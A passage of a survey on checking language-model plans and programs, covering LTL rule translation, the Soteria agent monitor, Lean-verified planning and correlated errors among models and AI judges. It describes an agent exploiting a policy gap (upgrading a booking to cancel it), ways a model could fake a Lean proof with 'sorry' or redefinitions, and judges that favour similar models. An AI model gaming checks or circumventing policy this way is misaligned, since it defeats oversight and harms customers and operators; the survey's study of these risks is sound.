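The most harmful error is in the second row, where the traveller pays for a hotel in a country they can't enter. A retry loop could lead the planner to this error. If the planner first proposes "hotel, then visa", the counterexample shows a visa with no booking after it. The planner could respond by swapping the two steps or by deleting the visa application, and the checker would accept either change.

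The choice of variables also affects which plans the formula accepts. If a variable represents the lasting fact that the hotel is booked instead of the act of booking it, then G (visa → F booked) also accepts a plan in which the hotel is booked before the visa arrives, because the hotel is still booked when it does.

Simple automatic tests don't catch the mistranslation. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) scores translated formulas separately on whether they parse, whether anything can satisfy them, whether they are trivial, and whether they are equivalent to a correct formula. The faulty visa formula parses, and some plans satisfy it and others don't, so it fails only the equivalence test. Running that test requires a correct formula, which a user who needs the translation doesn't have.

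Helping a small model write valid formulas doesn't ensure that the formulas have the intended meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), extra help with the notation raised the share of valid formulas from Mistral-7B from 10% to 92.8%, but the share with the intended meaning rose only from 7.1% to 38.5%. The larger Qwen2.5-14B reached 78.6% at best. One difficulty, according to *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), is that words such as "unless" leave the timing implicit.

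Newcomb and Ochoa tested stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Six models translated 15 requirements from real software documents five times each, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. Comparing each formula with a single answer would not have been enough, because an ambiguous sentence can have several correct translations. They concluded that general-purpose models do well enough to assist with this work under human supervision.

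Reviewers who can't read LTL can look at examples instead. *As You Wish* (2026) describes a system for farm robots in which one language model writes the mission and another writes the LTL formula. Before the formula goes to the model checker, a person or a language model has to approve example runs. For the visa rule, an example with a hotel and no visa would expose the fault. But if the reviewer approves a faulty formula, the system treats any violation as an error in the mission and requests a new one.

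### Rules that users can inspect

In *VeriPlan*, Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) had ordinary users review the rules. GPT-4 extracts rules from the user's request, matches each to one of six kinds of template, such as "sequential order", and fills in an LTL formula. It then translates the formula back into ordinary language. The user ticks the rules that are right and asks for new versions of the others. PRISM, another model checker, checks the plan against only the ticked rules, and GPT-4 gets up to three attempts at a plan that passes.

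The user also sets how strict each rule is with a slider. The system selects rules at random for each check and is less likely to include those with lower settings, which users may not expect. One participant, planning how to escort patients through a hospital, set the slider to 70% for the rule that nobody may travel alone, as a way of negotiating. The checker could then skip that rule altogether.

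Twelve people each worked on two of three tasks: moving a quarrelling family between hospital rooms, cooking a dinner with several dishes, and planning a busy week. For each task they used the full system, a version without sliders, a version without the rule review, and a language model alone. They rated the plans' quality higher with the full system than with the language model alone or the version without the rule review (p = 0.001 for both). They also found the full system more useful than any other version, but not significantly easier to use.

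All twelve users said that checking the rules gave them a sense of control. Without the review, five gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their rules and they couldn't correct the mistakes. So GPT-4 did make translation errors, and users noticed some of them. But the study measured opinions, and it doesn't report how many rules GPT-4 got wrong, how many of those the users ticked anyway, or how many of the final plans were good.

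People may miss an error in a rule even when they read it in ordinary language. One of VeriPlan's templates pairs the formula G (bakingCheesecake → F servingCheesecake) with the sentence "After baking the cheesecake, it will be served at some point in the future." The faulty visa formula has the same form, so its translation would be something like "After the visa is granted, the hotel will be booked at some point in the future," which many travellers would approve.

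Another printed template is looser than its own sentence. For a dinner party on Wednesday at 6:00 pm, it gives

G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty

On a generous reading, this formula means that whenever it is Wednesday at six, a dinner party follows at some point, so a party on Thursday would do. Under the usual rules for brackets, it requires an eventual party only if it is *always* Wednesday at six, so any plan that includes another time satisfies it, even one with no party. Removing the F and moving a bracket gives the intended rule, G ((Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → dinnerParty). A further step rewrites the formulas for PRISM, so the checker may have received different versions.

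*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group, replaced the sliders because users found the numbers confusing. Each rule is now either hard or soft. A model checker enforces the hard rules, such as "include vegetarian options", and a language model judges the soft ones, such as "keep a relaxing pace".

### Contracts and policies for agents

Soteria, a system from Princeton University and the software company Snowflake, checks the plans of agents that act through software tools, such as an airline's booking system. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), published in November, uses two kinds of rule. A *tool contract* states what must be true before a tool is called and what the tool guarantees afterwards. A *policy specification* is a formula about the whole sequence of calls. For example, every call that cancels a reservation must come after a call confirming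 that the passenger hasn't yet flown on that reservation.

A language model drafts both kinds of rule from the company's policy document and the descriptions of the tools. The researchers then inspect the drafts and write any missing rules by hand. They also go through the policy clause by clause to make sure that at least one formula covers each rule about changing data that can be checked from the tool calls. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 formulas across three benchmarks: 24 for an airline, 33 for a shop, and 41 for Toolathlon, a set of office and programming tasks.

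He and colleagues don't report what share of the 98 formulas the model drafted, or how many drafts they changed. They say they corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results, so their first review had missed some errors.

The agent writes its plan as a set of states and transitions, with conditions that decide which branch to take. Dafny, a tool for proofs about programs, then checks every branch against the rules. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer made it within the last 24 hours. Dafny rejects the plan because no step checks whether the passenger has flown. The agent gets up to eight tries. If no plan passes in full, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.

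During execution, a monitor checks each tool call against the same rules and blocks any call that would break one. The agent can then return to the plan to find another approach that the rules allow. Blocking alone often doesn't get the task done. In one study that Dantas and colleagues cite, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

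The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models tested.

| Benchmark | Completed without Soteria | Completed without Soteria or any violation | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop (114 tasks) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (43 tasks) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

With Soteria, no model broke a rule on any task. But the monitor and the scoring used the same formulas, as in the LLM-Modulo travel experiments, so this result shows that the monitor worked but not that the formulas captured the policies. The completion rates are more informative because the benchmarks had their own tests of task completion. The large gains for Opus didn't extend to every model. Over five airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation, compared with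 48.0% for the best rival, a difference that could be due to chance.

An agent can still depart from a verified plan, and it was the monitor that prevented most of the violations. In the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan and 12 with a verified plan built from reusable parts. Adding the monitor reduced the number to zero.

### Formulas looser than the policy

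He and colleagues print all 98 formulas next to the rules they express, so readers can check the translations. One airline rule sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. Its formula requires the amount to be either $100 or $50 per passenger, and another formula requires the flight to be cancelled or delayed, but neither makes the amount depend on whether the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent that paid three passengers a total of $300 for a delay, instead of $150, would therefore satisfy both formulas.

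Another formula lets any insured passenger cancel. In a sample plan in the same paper, an insured economy passenger who booked more than a day ago can cancel only for health or weather reasons. If the plan reflects the policy, the formula omits a condition.

A third gap is that the formulas can allow a workaround. In one test without Soteria, an agent upgraded a customer to business class, because business-class reservations can be cancelled, and then cancelled the reservation. He and colleagues write that the policy does not permit this. But if the agent had looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and confirmed that the customer hadn't flown, none of the 24 printed airline formulas would have ruled out the cancellation. The benchmark's scoring gave the agent full credit for it.

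## Programs delivered with machine-checked proofs

Tests run a program on a sample of inputs. In the Sokoban experiment, code that let the player walk through stones passed the unit tests because no test tried such a move. A proof can cover every input, and language models can now write programs together with proofs that a computer checks.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much tests miss in ordinary software. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote fixes for 500 real problems that users had reported. By the published percentages, 425 of the fixes passed every hidden test. Language models then searched for inputs on which a fix behaved differently from the developers' fix, and found one for 134 of the 425.

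### How a proof checker works

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. Suppose a language model writes this function for the number of hotel rooms that n travellers need if each room sleeps m:

```
def rooms (n m : Nat) : Nat := (n + m - 1) / m
```

The division drops any remainder, so three travellers in rooms for two need (3 + 2 − 1)/2 = 2 rooms. In the same file, a developer can state what the function should achieve:

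```
theorem enough_rooms (n m : Nat) (h : 0 < m) :
    n ≤ rooms n m * m ∧ rooms n m * m < n + m
```

In words, the rooms have at least n beds and fewer than m beds to spare, so one room fewer would not be enough. Both faulty pricing rules from the travel example violate this theorem. With three travellers and two beds per room, a single room is one bed short, and a room for each traveller leaves three spare beds when the theorem allows at most one.

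The model also has to write a proof that derives the theorem from the definitions. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds for all group and room sizes, no matter how the model found the proof or how many attempts failed. A person has to read the theorem's two-line statement, but not the proof.

The main things left to trust are the kernel and the statement, including all the definitions it uses. Pereira and colleagues also list the compiler and runtime system that execute the program, and the parser that reads the planning files.

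A model can also get a file past Lean without proving the intended theorem. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof, and a file can declare any statement an axiom. A model could also redefine a symbol so that the theorem looks the same but states something easier to prove. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, guard against this by rejecting files that change Lean's notation, requiring the exact wording of the theorem, allowing only Lean's standard axioms, and rechecking the finished file from scratch with a separate program.

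### One program for every problem in a domain

In a study published in September 2026, Stein and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write *generalized plans*, programs that take any problem from a domain and return a plan for it. In the Spanner domain, for example, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, picking up spanners on the way, and must tighten the loose nuts at the gate. Each spanner works only once, so the program collects every spanner and uses a different one on each nut.

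For each domain, GPT-5.6 Sol had to prove that its program, `solve`, has this property for every starting state s and goal g:

ValidInit(s) ∧ ValidGoal(s, g) → the plan solve(s, g) can be carried out from s and ends in a state that satisfies g

The model had a lot of help:

| Material given to the model | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Actions, states and the definition of a correct plan, in Lean | A conversion program, from the domain's PDDL file |
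| Constraints that define a valid problem | The researchers |
| Invariants, such as "every nut is either loose or tight" | The researchers |
| A strategy in pseudocode | An earlier study with language models, revised where necessary |
| Lemmas about what each action changes | A program, from the PDDL file |

The definition of a correct plan is itself a plan verifier. An ordinary program, not the model, derived it from PDDL files that people had written. The researchers argue in a written argument that this conversion preserves the meaning of the PDDL, but Lean doesn't check the conversion program.

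The theorem also depends on the constraints on valid problems. The printed Spanner program never reads the goal, because the constraints guarantee that every nut must be tightened and that there are enough spanners. Suppose a problem has two loose nuts and one spanner, and the goal is to tighten only the second nut. The problem is solvable, but the program would use the spanner on the first nut and fail. The theorem doesn't cover this problem, because it violates the constraints.

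When Lean rejected a proof, the model received the error message and wrote the whole proof again. This worked in seven of the 13 domains, after two to four versions. In the other six, GPT-5.6 Sol returned a message that a complete proof was too complex to write at once. The researchers then let it write a sketch with some lemmas still unproved. Their system added the parts to the file one at a time, kept those that Lean accepted, and prompted the model to repair only the part that failed. This produced proofs for five more domains, after 11 to 45 exchanges each. *P³* (2026) has the model plan a program and its proof together before writing either, to reduce such repairs.

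The twelve successes took between 9 and 54 minutes each, including the time to write the program. In the remaining domain, Transport, the program solved every easy and medium test problem from a planning competition, so it may well be complete despite the failure to find a proof.

### Search estimates that never exceed the true cost

In October 2026, Pereira and colleagues used Lean for a different part of planning, heuristics. A *heuristic* is a function that estimates the cost of reaching the goal from a given state. A* search, a standard algorithm, uses these estimates to decide which states to explore first. If the heuristic never overestimates, it is *admissible*, and any plan that A* finds has the lowest possible cost.

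Their system, LeanPlan, has GPT-5.6 Sol write a heuristic h for each domain and prove two properties:

- h(s) = 0 in every goal state s.
- h(s) ≤ c + h(s′) whenever an action of cost c leads from s to s′.

Admissibility follows by applying the second property at each step of a plan with costs c₁ to cₙ:

h(s₀) ≤ c₁ + h(s₁) ≤ c₁ + c₂ + h(s₂) ≤ … ≤ c₁ + … + cₙ + h(sₙ)

The last state is a goal, so h(sₙ) is zero and h(s₀) is at most the cost of the plan. This is true of every plan, including the one with the lowest cost.

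In a domain where a lift carries passengers, the generated heuristic is 2W + R + F. Each of the W waiting passengers has to board and leave, each of the R riding passengers has to leave, and the lift has to visit F other floors. If the lift is on floor 1 and two people on floor 2 want to go to floor 5, the estimate is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan also has six actions: two moves, two boardings and two exits.

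GPT-5.6 Sol produced heuristics with accepted proofs in all 13 domains, three of which were new. It took an average of 70 minutes and $17 per domain. Each proof relies on assumptions about the domain's problems, and LeanPlan checks these before searching. The checks exposed an error in a competition file, which listed an occupied tile as clear. Three of the 1,170 test problems failed the checks, so the proofs didn't apply to them.

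Such properties can also be tested without a proof. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (May 2026), Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp asked a model for heuristics that lead a simple search straight to the goal. They looked for counterexamples on training problems and sent any they found back to the model. A run needed only 3.4 candidate heuristics on average, and the final heuristics had the property on nearly all of the test problems, which were much larger. But the check covered only the training problems, and the system treated a heuristic as correct on a problem if time ran out before it found a counterexample.

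### Properties that are too easy to prove

Pereira and colleagues point out that a heuristic that always returns zero is also admissible. It has both properties in the list above but gives the search no guidance. They tested LeanPlan with an almost equally uninformative heuristic, which returns zero at a goal and one everywhere else, and it solved 162 of the 1,170 test problems. LeanPlan solved 348 with the generated heuristics, and Scorpion, a leading conventional planner, solved 272. Because a proof of admissibility doesn't show that a heuristic is useful, LeanPlan accepts one only if it also performs well on training problems.

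For a verifier, the equivalent of the zero heuristic is a program that rejects everything. It is provably sound because it never accepts a bad plan, just as a program that accepts everything is provably complete. Useless checkers of the first kind are a real risk. Yin and colleagues found that 76 of GPT-6-astra's 222 checkers accepted none of the good solutions, a failure that a proof of soundness would not have revealed.

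Leaving out half of a theorem can have the same effect. If the room theorem required only that there be enough beds, a function could satisfy it by booking one room per person, or even a thousand.

Assumptions can also make a theorem too easy to prove. If the constraints on valid Spanner problems contradicted each other, no problem would satisfy them, and the theorem would hold even for a program that always returned an empty plan. LeanPlan avoids this by requiring every training problem to satisfy its assumptions.

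### Validators that people have verified

People have already proved that some plan validators accept every valid plan and reject every invalid one. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) presents a validator for plans whose actions take time, verified in Isabelle/HOL, another proof checker. The validator extends a 2018 one by Abdulaziz and Lammich for plans without durations. One motivation was that VAL, a complicated C++ program, is hard to inspect for bugs.

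They first defined a valid plan without describing how to check one. Whenever an action starts or ends, its preconditions must hold, and so must any condition that an ongoing action needs throughout. Simultaneous actions must not interfere with each other, and the final state must satisfy the goal. They then proved that their program returns "valid Plan" if and only if the plan meets this definition. The theorem covers both soundness (the program accepts only valid plans) and completeness (it accepts every valid plan), so a validator that rejected everything would not satisfy it.

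The validator agreed with VAL on every test case from a 2014 competition and never took more than a second, although it was slower than VAL. The parser that reads the PDDL files has not been proved correct. The theorem also takes the action model as given, so with GPT-4's faulty "pick up" action, even a verified validator would accept a plan in which the household robot pulls the atlas out from under the notebook.

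### What a proof about a budget checker would require

For a generated budget checker, the corresponding theorem would be that for every request q, price list d and plan p,

check(q, d, p) = true ⟺ cost(q, d, p) ≤ budget(q)

Most of the work is in defining the cost. The definition has to include transport, meals and rooms, and take the number of travellers from the request. A checker that read the number from the plan could not be proved correct, because the theorem covers every plan, including one that lists one traveller when the request is for three. The definition also has to say how to price a hotel that isn't in the price list. TravelPlanner's code treats such a hotel as free.

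The definition must not just repeat the checker's code. If the definition and the code both charge one room for the whole group, the theorem is true but the checker is still wrong. The room theorem avoids this by describing the beds the travellers need instead of the calculation. To cover the whole request, the right-hand side of the formula would also have to include the minimum stay, the arrival time and everything else that makes a plan good.

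None of the projects above proves such a theorem about a plan verifier written by a language model. Stein et al. and Pereira et al. prove properties of programs that help produce plans, and Abdulaziz and Koller wrote their validator themselves. He et al. use Dafny to prove that each plan follows the rules. In one airline test, this worked for 65 of 68 plans when the model could use ready-made parts. Current models could probably prove a budget theorem, since it involves little more than sums and comparisons.

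The closest case, *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), checks single actions. A language model writes a Python function that decides whether an agent may take an action, along with conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. Nagini, a verifier for Python, then tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises its work, up to a maximum number of attempts.

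With GPT-4o, these functions made every decision correctly on a benchmark about access to hospital records. On a benchmark of web tasks, about 9% of the actions they blocked were permitted, and they let through 1% of the forbidden actions. The proofs can't rule out such errors, because a language model wrote the conditions and extracts the functions' inputs from the agent's text. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on users confirming that the conditions match what they meant.

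### From the user's sentence to the theorem

The weekend traveller must be home by 20:00 on Sunday. A model could write a checker that compares the train's arrival time with 20:00, and Lean could confirm that the checker accepts a plan exactly when the train arrives by then. But if the traveller lives an hour from the station, the checker would accept a train that arrives at 19:10 and gets them home at 20:10. The proof would be correct, but the theorem leaves out the journey home from the station.

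No further proof can show that the theorem matches the traveller's sentence, because a proof relates one formal statement to another and the sentence isn't formal. Someone would first have to translate it into logic, and that translation might also be unfaithful. Ma and colleagues likewise write that no guarantee can establish that a specification matches what someone meant by an informal request.

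The results suggest that writing the specification is now the harder part of the work. When Claude Opus 4.8 received a correct formal specification, it solved about 95% of the software problems, compared with 85% without one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by language models. About 43% failed because they left out behaviour that the problem report required, while under 4% were loose enough to let faulty code pass in the parts they did cover.

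Software can find some faults in a set of rules. *ActGov* (2026) uses a solver to check rules proposed by a language model for gaps and conflicts, and an administrator reviews the rules before use. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) have one model draft access rules from written policies and another criticise them. The resulting rules covered substantially more of the source text than earlier hand-coded ones. But a solver can't tell when a consistent set of rules misstates the policy, as with the mistranslated visa rule.

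People can still test a specification against examples, although the examples again cover only some cases. Ma and colleagues required each reference specification in their benchmark to accept the developers' fix and reject the faulty code it replaced. The traveller could similarly give the checker a train that reaches the station at 19:50. If the checker accepts it, the traveller can see that the rule ignores the journey home.

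## Whether a model's plans and its checkers share errors

A traveller can notice that a plan lacks a journey home even if the checker's rules don't require one. When a model writes both the plan and the checker, both depend on its understanding of the request, so they can share a mistake. Suppose a traveller asks to be home by Friday, meaning in time for work that morning, but the model takes this to mean by midnight on Friday. It books a train that arrives at 22:00 on Friday, then writes a checker that accepts any arrival before that midnight. The checker would reject a train that arrived on Saturday, but it accepts the 22:00 train, which arrives too late for work.

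Invented figures illustrate how much shared errors could matter. Suppose a checker misses 60% of the bad plans that rest on a misreading it shares with the planner, and 5% of other bad plans. If a tenth of bad plans rest on a shared misreading, the checker misses 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5% of all bad plans. If half of them do, it misses 32.5%.

The share of bad plans that get past the checker could grow as models improve. If a planner makes 100 bad plans, 90 from careless slips and 10 from misreadings the checker shares, a checker that misses 5% of the slips and 60% of the misreadings lets through 10.5 bad plans on average. A better planner might make only 10 slips but still have the 10 misreadings. It would make 80% fewer bad plans, but the checker would let through 6.5 of those 20, only 38% fewer than before.

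### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs give. The method is highly reliable if the programs fail independently. For example, if two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, they should both fail on only one in a million.

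Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data, evaluate 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

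The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i and failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is

1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇) is the chance that none fails, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. For these programs, that comes to about 127 inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The researchers counted 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

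Failures overlapped strongly in one pair of programs from different universities. The first program failed on 323 inputs and the second on 936, so less than one joint failure would be expected by chance. The second program failed on all 323 inputs where the first failed.

Some of the shared mistakes came from the same gap in understanding. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson thought the specification did not cause the mistakes, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

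About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The study suggests two explanations: some parts of a problem are harder than others, and compilers and tests may remove one-off mistakes but leave shared ones. The second may also apply to generated checkers, because a developer who debugs a checker until it runs smoothly may remove most of the slips but few of the misreadings.

The experiment used one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misstated what the two had done.

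### The same problem given to coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each for one version in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

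| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' did, but 3.7 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent system did not prevent this. In 81 of the 146 pairs where the programs were in different languages and both had failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

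Most of the overlap came from one geometry problem. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle often contains them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the condition allows a radius of 6, these programs wrongly report that the points don't fit.

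Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority output of each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. That group's failures probably occurred because two of its three members had the circle mistake.

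A broader study supports the same conclusion. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models attempt 224 programming problems. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then compared the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have produced. On average, a single program solved 88% of the problems, and a majority vote among five solved 91%. By the study's figures, five programs that failed independently would have solved about 95%. The table gives the share of the possible gain that groups of five achieved.

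| What the five programs have in common | All the same | At least two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, while telling a model to be unconventional or to reason step by step made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a user most needs a second opinion.

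But mixed groups were no more reliable in absolute terms. By majority vote, they solved 91% of the problems, while groups of five programs from one model solved 94%. This is probably because strong models had more programs that passed the basic tests, so they supplied more of the single-model groups. A varied group that includes weak models can do worse than several programs from one strong model.

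### Shared mistakes across companies

Models' errors also overlap when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, most of them with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second set of results, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Overlap was higher between models from the same company, and higher still between accurate models, even from different companies.

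The comparison with random choice overstates how alike the models are, since some wrong options would tempt anyone. But the cause of a shared error makes no difference to a user who relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

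Kim and colleagues also measured how shared errors affect judging. They had a judge model answer each question, then graded other models against its answers. Every judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because wrong answers that matched its own were marked correct. The overrating tended to be largest for models from the judge's own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for the same bias in judges that read free-text answers. Their measure of similarity corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often just by being right:

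κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models are each right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they instead agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than they would with independent errors, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. The full version of κ also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

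Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the link remained after controlling for the models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against 41%.

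Two studies, including one by Kim and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the strongest models failed in the most distinctive ways. Multiple-choice questions may explain part of the difference, because they offer every model the same few wrong answers, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways. It remains unclear which finding applies to plan checkers, since they are programs but depend on how a model interprets a request.

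In the most direct comparison of who should check whom, Lu and colleagues had models judge their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of other families. Judging another family's answers improved the results most. Better problem solvers tend to accept their own wrong answers. They were also more likely than weaker solvers to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Extra training in reasoning widened this difference. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, the judge accepted more wrong answers when the two models' written solutions were more alike.

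Checking also helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Adding up the prices in a plan resembles the first group of tasks. Deciding what "by Friday" means is closer to answering a factual question, because checking an interpretation is no easier than making one.

### Tests that copy the code

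A written test can also share errors with the code it tests if its writer bases it on what the code does instead of what it should do. Conventional test generators such as EvoSuite do this by design. They treat the current version as correct, so their tests can detect later changes but not existing faults.

In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) studied whether language models do the same. They took 36 real faults in Java programs, each with a test that exposed it, and removed the line of the test that states the expected result. They then asked GPT-4o-mini or StarCoder, both older models, to write that line. Some prompts contained only the rest of the test, some added the faulty method, and some added the whole class around it. They did not tell the models that the code had a fault. A good line makes the test fail on the faulty code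 and pass on the corrected code.

With the whole class in the prompt, 54% of the attempts met this standard, compared with 41% for the test alone, so seeing the faulty code helped more than it hurt. About 0.1% of lines passed on the faulty code and failed on the corrected code when the models saw no code, compared with 2.7% when they saw the faulty method and 0.9% when they saw the whole class. These three figures were calculated from the published percentages, assuming that those all count every attempt. The models rarely wrote the fault into the test. Far more often, the line didn't compile or failed on both the faulty and the corrected code.

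That is encouraging, but the models had a good deal of help. A person had already chosen inputs that exposed the fault, and the steps of the test hinted at what the code should do. In one case the test copied a list of permitted items and changed the original, and the model had to add a line confirming that the copy had not changed. A model writing the whole test would first have to think of changing the original. Some of the faulty checkers that Yin and colleagues examined had not been tested in this way.

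### Data and checker from one requirement

In *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*, Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025) had models produce both an answer and its checker. The task was to write text that meets a set of requirements, such as an email address with exactly one "@" sign, or to report that no such text exists. A model first wrote a separate checker for each requirement. The same model or a different one then had up to five tries at proposing a text.

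For explicit requirements like these, the Python checkers written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 gave the right verdict on every hand-made example, five good and five bad per requirement. Checkers in a logical notation were much worse, especially those written by the small Llama 3.1 8B. With hand-written checkers in the loop, GPT-4o produced a valid text for 92% of the sets that had one, compared with 78% without a checker. Three of the four models did over 95% as well with generated checkers as with hand-written ones.

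Chen and colleagues also let one model write checkers for another. DeepSeek-V3's checkers gave the most valid texts for three of the four proposing models, which suggests that a checker's quality mattered more than whether a different model wrote it. The requirements left little room for misreading, and they came from common programming exercises, so the models had probably seen similar ones in training.

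The researchers still identify one critical failure, in which the output and the checker are both wrong but agree. They don't report how often it happened. One of their requirements is a book number with exactly 10 characters, excluding hyphens. Suppose a model overlooks "excluding hyphens". It could propose "1-234-5678", which has ten characters only if the hyphens count, and write a checker that counts them too. The checker would accept the number, although it is two digits short.

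When a plan and its checker rest on the same reading of a request, their agreement is weak evidence that the plan is right, because they agree just as reliably when the reading is wrong. Suppose a model misreads one request in ten and otherwise makes no mistakes. If the plan and the checker always share a reading, the checker accepts every plan, and 90% of the accepted plans are right, the same as without a checker.

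Suppose the plan and the checker come from two independent readings of the request, each wrong one time in ten, and that two wrong readings match half the time. Both are right in 81% of cases, and both are wrong in the same way in 0.5%. So they agree in 81.5% of cases, and the plan is right in 99.4% of those. In the other 18.5% they disagree, so someone knows to look at the request again.

Some engineers proposed testing pairs of programs on large numbers of inputs without working out the right answers, assuming that any output on which both programs agreed was correct. Knight and Leveson objected to this method. Two earlier experiments had used it, so they could not have detected faults that led both programs to the same wrong output.

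### Reducing the overlap

Using a checker from another model family is the easiest and best-supported remedy. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from judges of other families, and mixed groups in Nogueira and colleagues' study achieved nearly twice as much of the possible gain as single-model groups. But the circle mistake appeared in programs from several companies. In the invented example, when half of the bad plans rest on misreadings, a checker from another family that missed 30% of the misreadings instead of 60% would still miss 17.5% of the bad plans. The other model also has to be good enough, because a weak one could lose more through its own errors than it gains by being different.

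Another precaution is to have the model write the checker before it sees any plan. This stops it from fitting the rules to a particular plan, for example by treating whatever the plan includes as the full list of expenses. None of these studies measures the effect on plan checkers, but models rarely copied faults from visible code, so the effect may be small. The model can also still misread the request. Knight and Leveson's students never saw each other's programs, and their mistakes still coincided. However, the precaution takes almost no extra work, since the model needs to know only the format of the plan.

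People who review the rules won't necessarily avoid the model's mistakes. The students made some of the same mistakes as each other, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. The person who made the request has an advantage over any expert because they know what they meant, but they need to see the rule in a form that exposes the misreading. If a system translates the Friday rule back as "The traveller must be home by Friday", it repeats the traveller's own words, and they will approve it. Translating it as "The traveller must be home by 23:59 on Friday" shows them the problem.

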